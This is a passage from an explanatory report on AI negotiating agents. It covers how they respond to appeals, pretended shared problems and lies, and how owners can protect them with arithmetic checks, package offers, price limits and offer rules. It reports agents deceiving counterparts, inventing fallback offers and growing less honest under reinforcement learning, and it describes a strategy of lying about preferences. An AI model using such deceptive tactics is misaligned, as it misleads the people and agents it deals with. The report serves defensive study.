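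Huang and colleagues report that familiar tactics, such as ultimatums and emotional appeals, often failed to win the low prices that absurd stories did. Against well-known moves, such as an extreme opening offer or an appeal to authority, sellers held their price, made a counteroffer without conceding, or named the tactic in their reasoning. But the article gives no failure rates for these tactics, so we can't tell how much better the absurd ones worked. It also describes the absurd tactics as reliably successful, which is hard to reconcile with a GPT-5 seller that avoided a loss in 199 of 200 games. Still, the rates are averages over thousands of tactics, and a counterpart could keep the few that worked and drop the rest.

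Huang and colleagues suspect that models resist familiar tactics because their training text contains many examples of them, and fall for absurd tactics because it contains few. It is unclear what this would mean for the shared-problem claim. Training text surely contains many appeals to common problems, but many of these are sincere, so a model may have learned to go along with them.

In the printed example closest to the remark that both sides lose if the talks drag on, the buyer describes each passing round as rising water and its $5 offer for the seller's beans as a "rescue boat". However, the buyer says that only the seller is in danger. The article does not report how often this tactic worked.

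A bigger obstacle to applying the study's results is that it counts a deal as a loss only if it is worse than walking away. If a tactic lowers the seller's price from $6 a bean to $5, the loss rate doesn't change. But a buyer with $30 to spend gets six beans instead of five, so the seller's total gain falls from $10 to $6 while the buyer's rises from $10 to $18.

By the same standard, the firm's agent could pay $108 for the monitor, or even $119, without making a loss. The low rates for GPT-5 and Gemini therefore don't show that these models resist a shared-problem claim, which a sender normally uses to get a larger part of the surplus while leaving the other side some gain. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* scores how much value an agent secures for its user when it buys goods or arranges meetings. Frontier models usually completed these tasks but often secured less value than they could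 have.

### Familiar appeals in a simulated market

There are some measurements of familiar appeals in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues. In this simulated market, AI assistants chose restaurants or building contractors for their customers. The researchers added one of several appeals to a business's description:

- **Authority:** The business claimed awards and certificates it did not have.
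- **Social proof:** It invented reviews and large numbers of satisfied customers.
- **Loss aversion:** It warned of dangers at competing businesses, such as food poisoning.

These appeals had little effect on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B made more payments to businesses that used them. Fake awards and invented popularity worked particularly well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, which are both small models. As in Sadab and colleagues' tournament, the same text affected different receivers very differently.

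The appeals appeared in advertisements and were meant to influence which business an assistant chose, not how much of a surplus it gave up. A model that ignores a fake award may not be good at resisting a seller who answers its objections.

Bansal and colleagues found that every model, including those that resisted these appeals, strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. The third proposal usually had almost no chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the model least affected by manipulation, yet in some tests it took the first proposal every time. A business could therefore benefit more from replying quickly than from any appeal. How good a deal an owner gets depends only partly on the model's resistance to persuasion.

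### When holding firm can lose the deal

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues tested persuasion in a setting where refusing has a downside. Two AI assistants had to agree on a time for a meeting between the people they worked for. Each person's preferred slot clashed with one of the other's appointments, but exactly one slot was convenient for both, so a compromise was always available. If the assistants didn't agree, there would be no meeting.

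When both assistants negotiated normally, they always agreed on a time, and almost always on an acceptable compromise. The researchers then told one of them, the sender, to secure its preferred slot by persuasion, without making anything up. In another version, they told it that it need not limit itself to the truth. The results depended on both the receiving model and the sender's instructions:

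| Receiving model | Persuasion: sender's slot | Persuasion: no meeting | Deception: sender's slot | Deception: no meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 62% | 53% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47% | 23% | 82% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 19% | 84% | 6% |

The outcome appeared to depend on both the receiving agent and the sender's approach. Persuasion almost never won the slot from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it succeeded in most runs against GPT-5.4 mini. When the sender was allowed to lie, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1 to 53 percent. Deception also had the largest effect in the study's other settings, where one agent reviewed another's requests.

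Persuasion did not raise the senders' average score. Smith and colleagues gave senders 1 point for the preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. Senders averaged 0.51 with or without persuasion, because the slots they won only offset the meetings they lost. With deception, the average rose to 0.78.

The persuasion results do not isolate the effect of the senders' arguments, because senders were also instructed to hold out for their preferred slot unless the situation really changed. In every run that ended without a meeting, the sender had insisted on that slot to the end. Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini may have given in because the other assistant wouldn't accept a different slot, regardless of the reasons it gave.

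Smith and colleagues classify framing as persuasion and false statements as deception. The seller's message about $108 is persuasion under this division. A seller who invents a high cost of delay is using deception, which worked better than persuasion against all three models.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show that a firm agent can miss a compromise. It offered a slot that suited both sides in 94 percent of the persuasion runs, but only 37 percent ended with that compromise. In the monitor example, the firm gains $12 if the agent accepts $108. If the agent insists on $100, the firm gains $20 when the seller gives in and nothing when the talks fail. Ignoring the cost of delay, insisting earns more on average only if the seller gives in more than 60 percent of the time. If the talks ended in the same proportions as Claude Sonnet 4.6's negotiations, insisting would earn about $7.50 on average,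 less than the $12 from conceding.

A real seller would probably be more flexible than these senders, because it would lose its $20 gain if the talks failed. An owner who buys often may also accept some failed negotiations to avoid a reputation for paying whenever a seller asks. But refusing can be a mistake when failed talks would lose a surplus, even though it is always right for an agent holding $100.

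### Stronger models and instructed manners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used trades of real goods to compare the effect of the model with the effect of its instructions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then traded without further human involvement. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

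Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of being Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals than those with Haiku.

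Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but mainly because their owners had asked for higher prices in the interviews. After accounting for that, the difference was about $1 and could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

The evidence on how the model affects outcomes is stronger than the evidence on how negotiating manner does. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but employees chose their own instructions, and Claude later judged from the interviews which were aggressive. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect of manner. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

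One employee asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In one of the all-Opus markets, this agent pretended to wipe away a tear and offered $55 for a folding bike listed at $75. The Opus seller proposed splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. Anthropic also describes a broken folding bike, apparently the same one, that sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, although the buyer and the owner were the same. One bike proves little, but here the price depended much more on the seller's model than on the buyer's appeal.

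The employees didn't seem to notice when a weaker model represented them. On a 1-to-7 scale, where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and those by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could explain. An owner whose agent regularly concedes a few dollars too much may not notice either, particularly if each deal looks reasonable.

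### How these results fit the gains from personas

In NegotiationArena, feigned desperation raised an agent's payoff by about 20 percent. This is compatible with the finding that requesters explain only 2 percent of the variance, because the two studies measured different things. Every receiver in the NegotiationArena tests ran on the same GPT-4 model, so differences between receivers could not affect the result. Sadab and colleagues compared the effect of changing the requester with the effect of changing the holder, and their holders ranged from models that gave nothing to one that gave away most of its money.

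A 20 percent increase in the tournament's average transfer would be about $4, less than the $6.50 difference that Sadab and colleagues treated as too small to matter when they tested changes to the appeal. A plea can therefore bring a worthwhile gain against a particular receiver, even though the choice of receiver matters more overall.

Some of the gain from a persona may also come from making bigger demands or holding out longer, as the senders in the scheduling study did. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) found that angry buyers drew relatively steep concessions from sellers but rarely reached agreement, while happy buyers won smaller concessions and reached more agreements. Counting only completed deals will therefore make anger seem more profitable than it does when failed negotiations are included.

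Fear of losing the deal is probably one reason pleas work. The buyer in Jeon and colleagues' example gave the desperate seller its last 2 ZUP because it thought the seller might otherwise walk away. A holder of $100 has no reason to fear that, since it keeps the money if the requester leaves. Sadab and colleagues suggest that the holder's share may be smaller when the requester has more leverage. The tournament may therefore understate the sender's influence in a normal negotiation, especially that of a seller whose message is about what both sides will lose without a quick deal.

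## How to tell a real common problem from a pretended one

Either an honest or a manipulative seller could write that both sides lose if the talks drag on, so the firm's agent can learn very little from that claim alone. It can learn more by calculating how the proposal would affect each side financially and by watching how the seller responds to other ways of ending the delay. The checks below are based on arithmetic and research with people. None of the experiments covered so far tested them on an AI agent facing a false shared-problem claim.

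### Separating what creates value from what moves money

Suppose, as before, that the price under discussion is $100. If the agent refuses the seller's demand, three more rounds follow, each costing each side $1, and the deal then closes at $100. This table shows how much better or worse off each side would be under other proposals:

| Proposal | Firm | Seller | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now at $92 | +$11 | −$5 | +$6 |
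| Close now at $100 | +$3 | +$3 | +$6 |
| Close now at $108 | −$5 | +$11 | +$6 |
| Close now at $95 with Thursday delivery | +$8 | +$8 | +$16 |
| Close now at $108 with Thursday delivery | −$5 | +$21 | +$16 |

Closing three rounds sooner saves each side $3 at any price. Raising the price from $100 to $108 transfers $8 from the firm to the seller and creates no value. Thursday delivery creates value by saving the seller $10, but in the last row the seller keeps all of it and takes $8 more.

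A real agent could fill in only the firm's column, since it doesn't know the seller's costs. It can still test the seller's argument by setting the price back to $100 and checking whether the promised benefit remains. Here the benefit remains, so the delay can't be the reason for the extra $8.

A higher price is sometimes part of a change that benefits both sides. If the seller raises the price by $8, to $108, and adds a warranty that costs it $3 and is worth $10 to the firm, the firm is $2 better off and the seller is $5 better off. The agent therefore has to compare each price increase with what the firm gets in return.

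The arithmetic also can't rule out that the monitor costs the seller $105. If it does, there would be no deal at $100, but a deal at $108 would create a surplus of $15. The seller could support this claim about cost with an invoice, and it has nothing to do with delay. The check is useful here because it shows which claim the demand depends on.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a short negotiation in which both sides mention a common interest but propose prices that don't follow from it. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over an item that cost the seller $35 and was worth $41.40 to the buyer. Each knew its own figure and that some price would benefit both. The seller said so and asked for $70. The buyer called for "a fair middle ground" and offered $32. Neither price would have benefited both, and both agents ended up with nothing. One conversation can't show that either agent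 meant to mislead, but each could have seen that the other's price wasn't a middle ground by comparing it with its own figure.

### Offering a remedy that leaves the price alone

The agent can also take the seller's complaint at face value and solve it. If delay is the problem, the agent can offer to close immediately at $100. This remedy is neutral in that it leaves the price where it stood in the talks, though the agent can't know whether that price also divides the surplus equally.

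The seller's answer is evidence about what it wants. Call a seller sincere if it mainly wants the delay to end, and insincere if it mainly wants the $8 and uses the delay as an argument. Suppose that the agent considers both equally likely, that 80 percent of sincere sellers would accept $100 now, and that only 20 percent of insincere ones would. Out of 100 sellers, 10 of the 50 sincere ones would refuse, and so would 40 of the 50 insincere ones. A seller who refuses is therefore insincere with a probability of 40/50, or 80 percent. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is:

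P(insincere | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

These rates are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them:

| Probability of insincerity before the test | Sincere sellers who accept | Insincere sellers who accept | Probability of insincerity after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 67% |
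| 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The second row matters for a firm that mostly deals with honest suppliers. Even after a refusal, the seller is probably sincere. It may have higher costs than the agent thinks, or the person writing may need a manager's approval to sell at $100. The agent should ask why the seller refused before drawing a conclusion.

The test is more useful for deciding how far to believe the seller's other statements than for deciding whether to pay $108, because the extra $8 costs the firm the same whatever the seller's motive. For example, suppose the seller falsely claims to lose $4 a round when it really loses $1. An agent with an other-regarding weight (λ) of 0.25 would concede the $8 if it fully believed the claim. If the agent gives the claim a 20 percent chance of being true and otherwise assumes $1, it expects the seller to lose $1.60 a round. It will then concede at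 most $5.60, so it rejects the demand.

A refusal can also contradict a specific claim. At $100, the seller gains $20 immediately. If it really lost $4 a round, three more rounds would cost it $12, so even getting $108 at the end would leave it with only $16, and it should not turn down $100 now. A seller that loses only $1 a round can reasonably hold out if it sees a better than 37.5 percent chance of getting the $108.

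### How a counterpart could pass the test

An insincere seller that expects the test could accept $100. If insincere sellers accept as often as sincere ones, the owner can't use the answer to tell them apart, as the last row of the table shows. But an insincere seller that accepts gives up the $8, so the owner loses nothing by failing to identify it.

The greater danger is a seller who raises the price under discussion before mentioning the delay. Suppose the agent opens at $80 and the seller at $120, and they move towards the midpoint of $100. If the seller had opened at $136 instead, the midpoint would have been $108. The seller could then complain about the delay, wait for the agent to suggest closing at the current price, and accept at once. The agent would conclude that the seller was sincere and pay $108.

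Language-model agents seem particularly exposed to this. In NegotiationArena they tended to split the difference between offers, and Cosentino and colleagues found that opening prices shaped final prices far more than the agents' priorities did. As a precaution, an agent could take the neutral price from outside the talks, such as the usual price of similar refurbished monitors. It could also offer a remedy that sets no price, such as having each side send at most one more message, which limits the delay without rewarding an extreme opening offer.

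### Why stated preferences are weak evidence

The agent could also ask the seller what it cares about, but the seller can lie, and the most profitable lies may sound fair. Gratch and colleagues, whose fruit-basket example showed how a negotiator can feign a conflict of interest, worked out how an agent should choose such lies. The lying agent looks for the false preferences that give it the highest real payoff while still making the deal seem fair and efficient to the other side. A deal seems fair if both sides appear to gain about equally, and efficient if no other deal appears better for one side without hurting the other.

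A deceptive negotiator who knows the other side's preferences will often claim to share them exactly. Suppose two negotiators are dividing a pear, a banana and an apple. The liar values them at 3, 2 and 1, and the other person values them at 1, 2 and 3. The liar claims to have the other person's values, offers the apple as a concession, and takes the pear and the banana. By the claimed values, each side gets 3, but the liar actually gets 5. If both had been honest and shared the banana, each would have received 4.

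Gratch and colleagues simulated all 14,400 combinations of rankings in a negotiation over five issues. A liar who knew the other side's ranking never did worse by lying than by being honest. A liar who first had to discover the ranking could ask whether the other side preferred apples to oranges, then claim the same preference. This tactic worked well overall, but honesty sometimes produced a better result, depending on how many questions the agent asked before making an offer.

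In the experiment with 75 people, most participants accepted the liar's offer, and participants trusted the liar about as much as the honest negotiator (3.15 and 3.04 on a five-point scale). A third version of the opponent asked questions but revealed none of its own preferences, and only 56 percent accepted its offer. People apparently expected information in return for their own, and false information satisfied them. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it asks about the seller's preferences and takes the answer as a sign of good faith.

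Language models sometimes invent claims about their position without an explicit strategy for lying. Shah and colleagues found that some models in their house negotiations made up fallback offers, o4-mini most of all. Training may make this worse. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to reward agents for their bargaining results made them stronger bargainers but less honest. A separate language model with complete information about each negotiation judged their honesty.

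Software that infers preferences from conversation can also be misled by a pretended common problem. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a method that combines a counterpart's offers with its messages. It performed better than methods that used only the offers or asked a language model to guess the preferences directly. However, it assumes that people mean what they say, and the paper leaves bluffing and deception to future work.

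Gratch and colleagues suggest testing a stated preference with a counteroffer that would be worth the same to the other side if the statement were true. In the fruit-basket example, the man can suggest that the woman take the oranges instead of the apples. She would not mind if she liked both equally, as she claims. Because she doesn't like them equally, she has to accept a bad deal or contradict herself.

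The firm's agent can do this with the delivery date. Suppose the seller falsely claims that Thursday delivery would cost it $5 more than delivery tomorrow, and asks for $105 instead of $100. The agent can offer to take delivery tomorrow at $100. The seller would gain the same from either deal if its claim were true. In fact, it would gain $35 from Thursday delivery at $105 and only $20 from delivery tomorrow at $100, so it has a strong reason to keep pushing for Thursday. Either date suits the firm, and it saves $5 if the seller agrees to tomorrow.

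### Learning from a choice between packages

The agent can offer the seller several packages that are worth the same to the firm and learn about the seller's preferences from the one it picks. This choice is better evidence than the seller's statements because picking the wrong package would cost the seller money.

To build the packages, the agent needs a value for each option. *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recommends a points system ("MESOs" are multiple equivalent simultaneous offers). A negotiator who much prefers London to New York might give London 100 points and New York 50. The negotiator then adds up the points for every issue in each package and adjusts the packages until their totals match.

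The firm can use dollars instead of points. Suppose that payment is normally due in 30 days, and that paying today would cost the firm $2 but be worth $5 to the seller. The agent could open with these packages:

| Price | Delivery | Payment | Firm's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | Tomorrow | In 30 days | $25 | $15 |
| $95 | Thursday | In 30 days | $25 | $25 |
| $93 | Tomorrow | Today | $25 | $18 |

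The agent knows only what the firm gains from each package and has no preference about which one the seller takes. If the seller chooses Thursday delivery, the agent learns that the date matters to the seller. To hide this, the seller would have to take a package worth at least $7 less to it. If the seller's main problem were a shortage of cash, and early payment were worth, say, $15 to it, it would choose the last package. If the seller rejects all three and repeats its demand for $108, its main concern is probably neither delivery nor payment, although its costs could still be higher than the agent assumes.

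Research with people supports the method. *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compared a choice of first offers with a single package in six experiments. Offering a choice improved both the economic results and the relationship between the negotiators. According to *The Negotiator's Dilemma*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recipients also made less aggressive counteroffers, and two packages worked about as well as three. The article warns that a larger number could overwhelm the other side.

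These results concern first offers, so the firm's agent should send its packages at the start. If the talks have already reached $100, a return to $95 would look like a retreat. The experiments also don't show how well a language model would use what it learns. The agents in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations often knew the other side's priorities and still got little in return for their concessions, even when they had to name a trade before each offer. Packages with equal values would protect the owner's share when the other side picks one, but the agent could still give it away in later rounds.

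### How well language models judge a hidden counterpart

All of this requires the agent to draw conclusions from offers and messages. TERMS-Bench measures how well 13 agents do this. Zhang and colleagues gave each rule-based counterpart a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model put the counterpart's decisions into words but could not change them. Every agent played the same 1,800 negotiations and had to report its beliefs about the counterpart during each one.

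All 13 agents kept less of the surplus when a counterpart's messages reflected its real stance than when the messages revealed little, even though the informative messages should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.9 percent of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, or from $0.36 to $2.52 on a $40 surplus. For nine of the agents, the loss was too large to attribute to chance.

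Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that warm messages led agents to concede too much and pressing ones made their behaviour brittle. The comparison doesn't separate the two kinds of message, and none of the counterparts claimed a shared problem. But if this explanation is right, a friendly message can cost an agent money even when it contains accurate information.

The loss was smaller for all eleven models that Zhang and colleagues retested with product descriptions and price ranges based on Amazon data. They suggest that a public reference price partly protected the agents from overreacting to messages. This fits the advice to take the neutral price from outside the talks, although the retests also changed the size of the surplus relative to the range of possible prices.

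The most advanced agents were worst at judging the counterpart's stance, and their errors about the counterpart stayed the same or grew over ten rounds. More accurate beliefs also did not guarantee better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 agents but kept about 60 percent of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept 69 percent.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave some agents the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have assigned to each type of counterpart. This closed 18 percent of the gap between the agent's results and those of the best strategy the researchers could calculate for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. Revealing the counterpart's actual type helped the stronger models much more.

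An agent may therefore correctly estimate an 80 percent chance that its counterpart is insincere and still fail to act on that estimate. A partial remedy is to keep the probability outside the model's free-form reasoning. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), a language model only rates how well each message fits each of six possible orders of the counterpart's priorities, and an explicit calculation updates the probabilities at every turn. This would let an owner check the agent's estimates at each turn, but the agent would still need to turn them into an offer.

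*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions help with this last step. Five parties negotiated over a project with five issues, and a deal needed four votes. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail but had to give plausible reasons for its votes. The same parties played 20 games in a row. After each game, the honest agents gave every other party a trust score from 0 to 1, and only these scores carried over to the next game.

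One of the three scoring methods was the beta reputation system. In its simplest form, the score is the number of good experiences plus one, divided by the total number of experiences plus two. A monitor supplier who had accepted a neutral remedy once in four purchases would score (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.33. Sarker and colleagues also gave recent games more weight than old ones. In the other two methods, the language model scored each party against a fixed list of criteria or by its own judgement.

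In the main setting, all three methods ranked the saboteur as the least trusted party in at least 82.5 percent of assessments by the fifth game. But agents given only the trust scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without them. With added instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting, Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than without scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the other parties more accurately in its best condition, but it benefited less and showed no significant gain in the main setting.

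The agents needed both accurate scores and instructions on using them. When Sarker and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the scores with random numbers or gave every party the same score, agreement did not rise significantly.

If the same holds for the monitor purchase, "be careful with insincere sellers" is too vague an instruction. A more useful one would be that if the seller refuses to close now at $100 and gives no reason the agent can check, the agent should ignore the seller's claimed losses and concede no more than the $3 the firm itself would save. But the saboteur in these games wanted no deal, while the seller wants a deal on better terms, and nobody has shown that such an instruction works against the seller's tactic. A hard limit of $120 would not stop the tactic either, since it allows both $100 and $108.

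### The cost of suspecting every appeal

An agent can also be too suspicious. David Lax and James Sebenius (1986), quoted in the University at Buffalo's student reading guide *Creating & Claiming Value* (2022), called this problem the negotiator's dilemma. Negotiators create value by being open about what they want, but a counterpart can exploit that openness to claim a larger share. Negotiators who protect themselves by concealing and exaggerating may never find the value that both sides could have shared.

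The delivery date can illustrate the dilemma. Either side can admit that Thursday suits it or pretend that it is a sacrifice and ask for compensation. These are plausible results:

| | Seller is open | Seller pretends |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is open** | Thursday at $95: firm $25, seller $25 | Thursday at $105: firm $15, seller $35 |
| **Agent pretends** | Thursday at $85: firm $35, seller $15 | Tomorrow at $100: firm $20, seller $20 |

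Whatever the other side does, each earns more by pretending. But if both pretend, neither suggests Thursday, and they lose $10 between them. With these numbers, the choice is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

An agent that treats every appeal to common interest as a trick turns down Thursday delivery even when the seller is honest, and ends up with the $20 in the bottom right. If the seller ends the talks, the firm gets nothing. *On creating and claiming value in negotiation* (Bac, 2001) describes a similar outcome in a mathematical model where some offers are misleading attempts to claim value. In the early rounds, both sides may reject every proposal without inspecting it, and they look for real improvements only as the deadline approaches. Waiting that long would hurt a firm whose problem is delay, even if it avoided being deceived.

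The trust experiment shows that suspicion can fall on the wrong party. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used the fixed list of criteria, only 27 to 30 percent of its votes on distrusted parties' proposals were on the saboteur's. Most were on proposals from honest parties that bargained hard. Agents also accepted fewer offers from parties they distrusted, even when the offer was better for them than no deal. The monitor's seller might likewise refuse $100 because it bargains hard, without having lied about anything.

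In about 90 percent of the failed games with Gemini agents that used trust scores, an honest party had proposed a deal that was good enough for every honest party, but it failed because one of them joined the saboteur in voting against it. These agents usually knew whom to distrust, but they held out for better terms and almost never noticed that their own vote would decide the result.

The firm's agent can limit this risk by testing proposals instead of reacting to phrases. Offering to close at $100 keeps the deal open and costs at most another round, or $1. If the seller writes that delay hurts both sides and then proposes Thursday delivery at $97, accepting would leave the firm $6 better off than negotiating for three more rounds and closing at $100. The agent might ask for another dollar or two off, but it has no good reason to reject the offer.

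## Protecting an agent by limits, separate offer rules and training

The checks in the previous section help only if the agent acts on their results, and agents often don't. An owner can rely less on the agent's judgement by limiting the deals it can make, taking the price decision away from the language model, or retraining the model. The studies in this section tested these defences against begging, insulting, stubborn or greedy counterparts. None of those counterparts presented its demand as a shared problem, so we have to infer from each defence's design what it would do about the $108.

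### A price limit enforced in code

The simplest defence is a few lines of ordinary code that check every price before the agent offers or accepts it. For the monitor, the code would block any price above the firm's reservation price of $120, whatever the seller writes.

A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is less reliable. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) told language-model buyers their budgets and counted how often they offered more. Llama 3.3 70B exceeded its budget in 16 percent of negotiations with an ordinary seller and in 52 percent with a stubborn one. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never did, so this problem may be disappearing in the strongest models.

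A model that is given its limit may also reveal it. In one test in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a small untrained buyer model disclosed its reservation price or budget in 62 percent of its opening messages. Code can enforce a limit that the model is never given. But if the agent accepts any offer the code allows, a seller can still find the limit by asking for $130, then $125, then $120, until the agent accepts.

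The limit does not block the $108 demand, and it would even allow a price of $119, which would leave the firm with $1 of the $40 surplus. Liu and colleagues print a negotiation in which a buyer agent stayed within its limit and still got none of the surplus. The buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that had cost the seller $23.24. It opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it offered $56 and called this its maximum budget. The seller accepted and got the entire surplus of $32.76.

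The firm could set the limit below its reservation price, for example at $100. This would block the $108, but also some deals worth making. Suppose that some sellers have costs of $80 and will push the price to $108 if they can, but would settle for $100. Others have costs of $110 and settle at $115:

| Limit | Firm's gain from an $80-cost seller | Firm's gain from a $110-cost seller |
|---|---|---|
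| $120 | $12 | $5 |
| $100 | $20 | $0 |

The lower limit gains $8 with each low-cost seller and loses $5 with each high-cost one, so it pays off if more than 5 in 13 sellers, or about 38 percent, have low costs. A firm that knows its market can estimate that share, but a fixed limit can't adjust to each seller.

### Letting a formula decide the price

An offer rule restricts the language model more than a limit does. It is a fixed procedure outside the model that decides what to offer and when to accept, so the model only writes the messages. Xia and colleagues proposed such a method for buyers in 2024. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a deterministic offer generator calculated the prices and the language model put them into words.

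*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a more elaborate offer rule, designed for freight brokers, who hire carriers to transport other companies' goods and want to pay them as little as possible. Market prices can change while a broker is negotiating, so the rule has to adapt without withdrawing an earlier offer, because a carrier might take a withdrawal as bad faith.

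The rule would work as follows if the firm used it to buy the monitor:

1. **Set three prices.** A pricing model supplies a floor, a target and a ceiling. Suppose these are $80, $100 and $120.
2. **Calculate an offer for each round.** With T rounds in total, the offer in round t is floor + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − floor). If β (beta) is 1, the offers rise in equal steps. A higher β concedes more at the start, and a lower one holds out until near the end.
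3. **Choose β from the size of the gap.** The rule divides a constant, c, by the percentage gap between floor and target. When the gap is small, there is little to win by holding out, so the rule concedes quickly to secure the deal. Nguyen and colleagues set c to 3, which suits the narrow price ranges in freight. The monitor's gap is 25 percent, so c = 3 would keep the offer down to about $83 in the eighth of ten rounds. Setting c to 25 gives β = 1 and equal steps of $2.
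4. **If the target changes, find an anchor and resume from there.** The rule looks for the earliest round on the new schedule whose offer is at least as high as the last one it made, and continues from that point.
5. **Accept any price that is no worse than the rule's own current offer.**
6. **Have the language model write the message.**

For example, suppose the firm has offered $90 in the fifth round when the market price falls and the target drops to $92. The gap is now 15 percent, so β becomes 25/15, or about 1.67:

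| Round | Old schedule | New schedule without an anchor | New schedule with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $92.00 | $88.83 | $90.50 |
| 7 | $94.00 | $89.69 | $91.26 |
| 8 | $96.00 | $90.50 | $92.00 |
| 9 | $98.00 | $91.26 | $92.00 |
| 10 | $100.00 | $92.00 | $92.00 |

Without the anchor, the firm would go back on its $90 offer in the sixth round. The first offer of at least $90 on the new schedule is $90.50, in the eighth round, so the rule continues from there. If the target had fallen to $88, below the firm's earlier offer, the rule would have stayed at $90.

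With a target of $100, an agent using this rule refuses $108 in every round and never offers more than $100. Nothing the seller writes about delay affects the calculation. An extreme opening price doesn't either, whereas the language-model agents in earlier experiments tended to split the difference between offers.

### How well the freight rule bargains

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule in 115,125 simulated negotiations over the price of invented loads. They measured savings as a share of the range from floor to ceiling, counting only completed deals. In one comparison, the rule and a language-model broker (GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI) faced the same five types of scripted carrier:

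| | Offer rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed, all carriers | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Deals closed with hardliners, who barely move | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Deals closed with carriers that open very high | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Average savings per deal | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Withdrawn offers per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The rule saved more per deal than the model but rarely closed a deal with a stubborn carrier. When failed negotiations are counted as zero savings, the averages were nearly equal, at about 0.444 for the rule and 0.447 for the model. The model had instructions to concede more as the deadline approached, because losing a load would cost more than paying slightly extra. A model with firmer instructions might have saved more per deal and closed fewer deals.

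The rule's advantage over simpler formulas is also limited. In the larger set of tests, a fixed formula with β = 0.6 closed slightly more deals than the new rule and saved more on each. However, the fixed formula sometimes withdrew an offer, which the new rule never does.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the scripted carriers with language models playing similar characters. The rule closed 75.8 percent of these deals, with savings of 0.707. The stubborn characters were easier to deal with when a language model played them. The carriers' messages couldn't affect the price because the rule doesn't take them as input.

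But a counterpart can still exploit the rule by waiting. Claims that time is running out don't affect the offer, but it rises every round. The rule's savings were 0.666 against carriers that stayed firm for most of the talks and conceded only at the end, compared with 0.813 against cooperative carriers. A monitor seller who stalls until the tenth round gets $100, while one who agrees in the second gets $84. The target limits this loss, but a seller that has learned the schedule still has a reason to stall while complaining about the delay.

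The connection between the rule and the language model is another weak point. If a model converts the seller's text into a number for the rule, it might enter $92 when a message calls $108 "effectively $92 after the savings." The model could also promise something the rule has not approved. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the rule protects against prompt injection because it never processes a carrier's messages. They did not test this, and in the negotiations with language-model carriers, the broker used no model and sent template messages. An owner who adds a model would still need code that compares the price in the final agreement with the one the rule approved.

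### What a price formula misses

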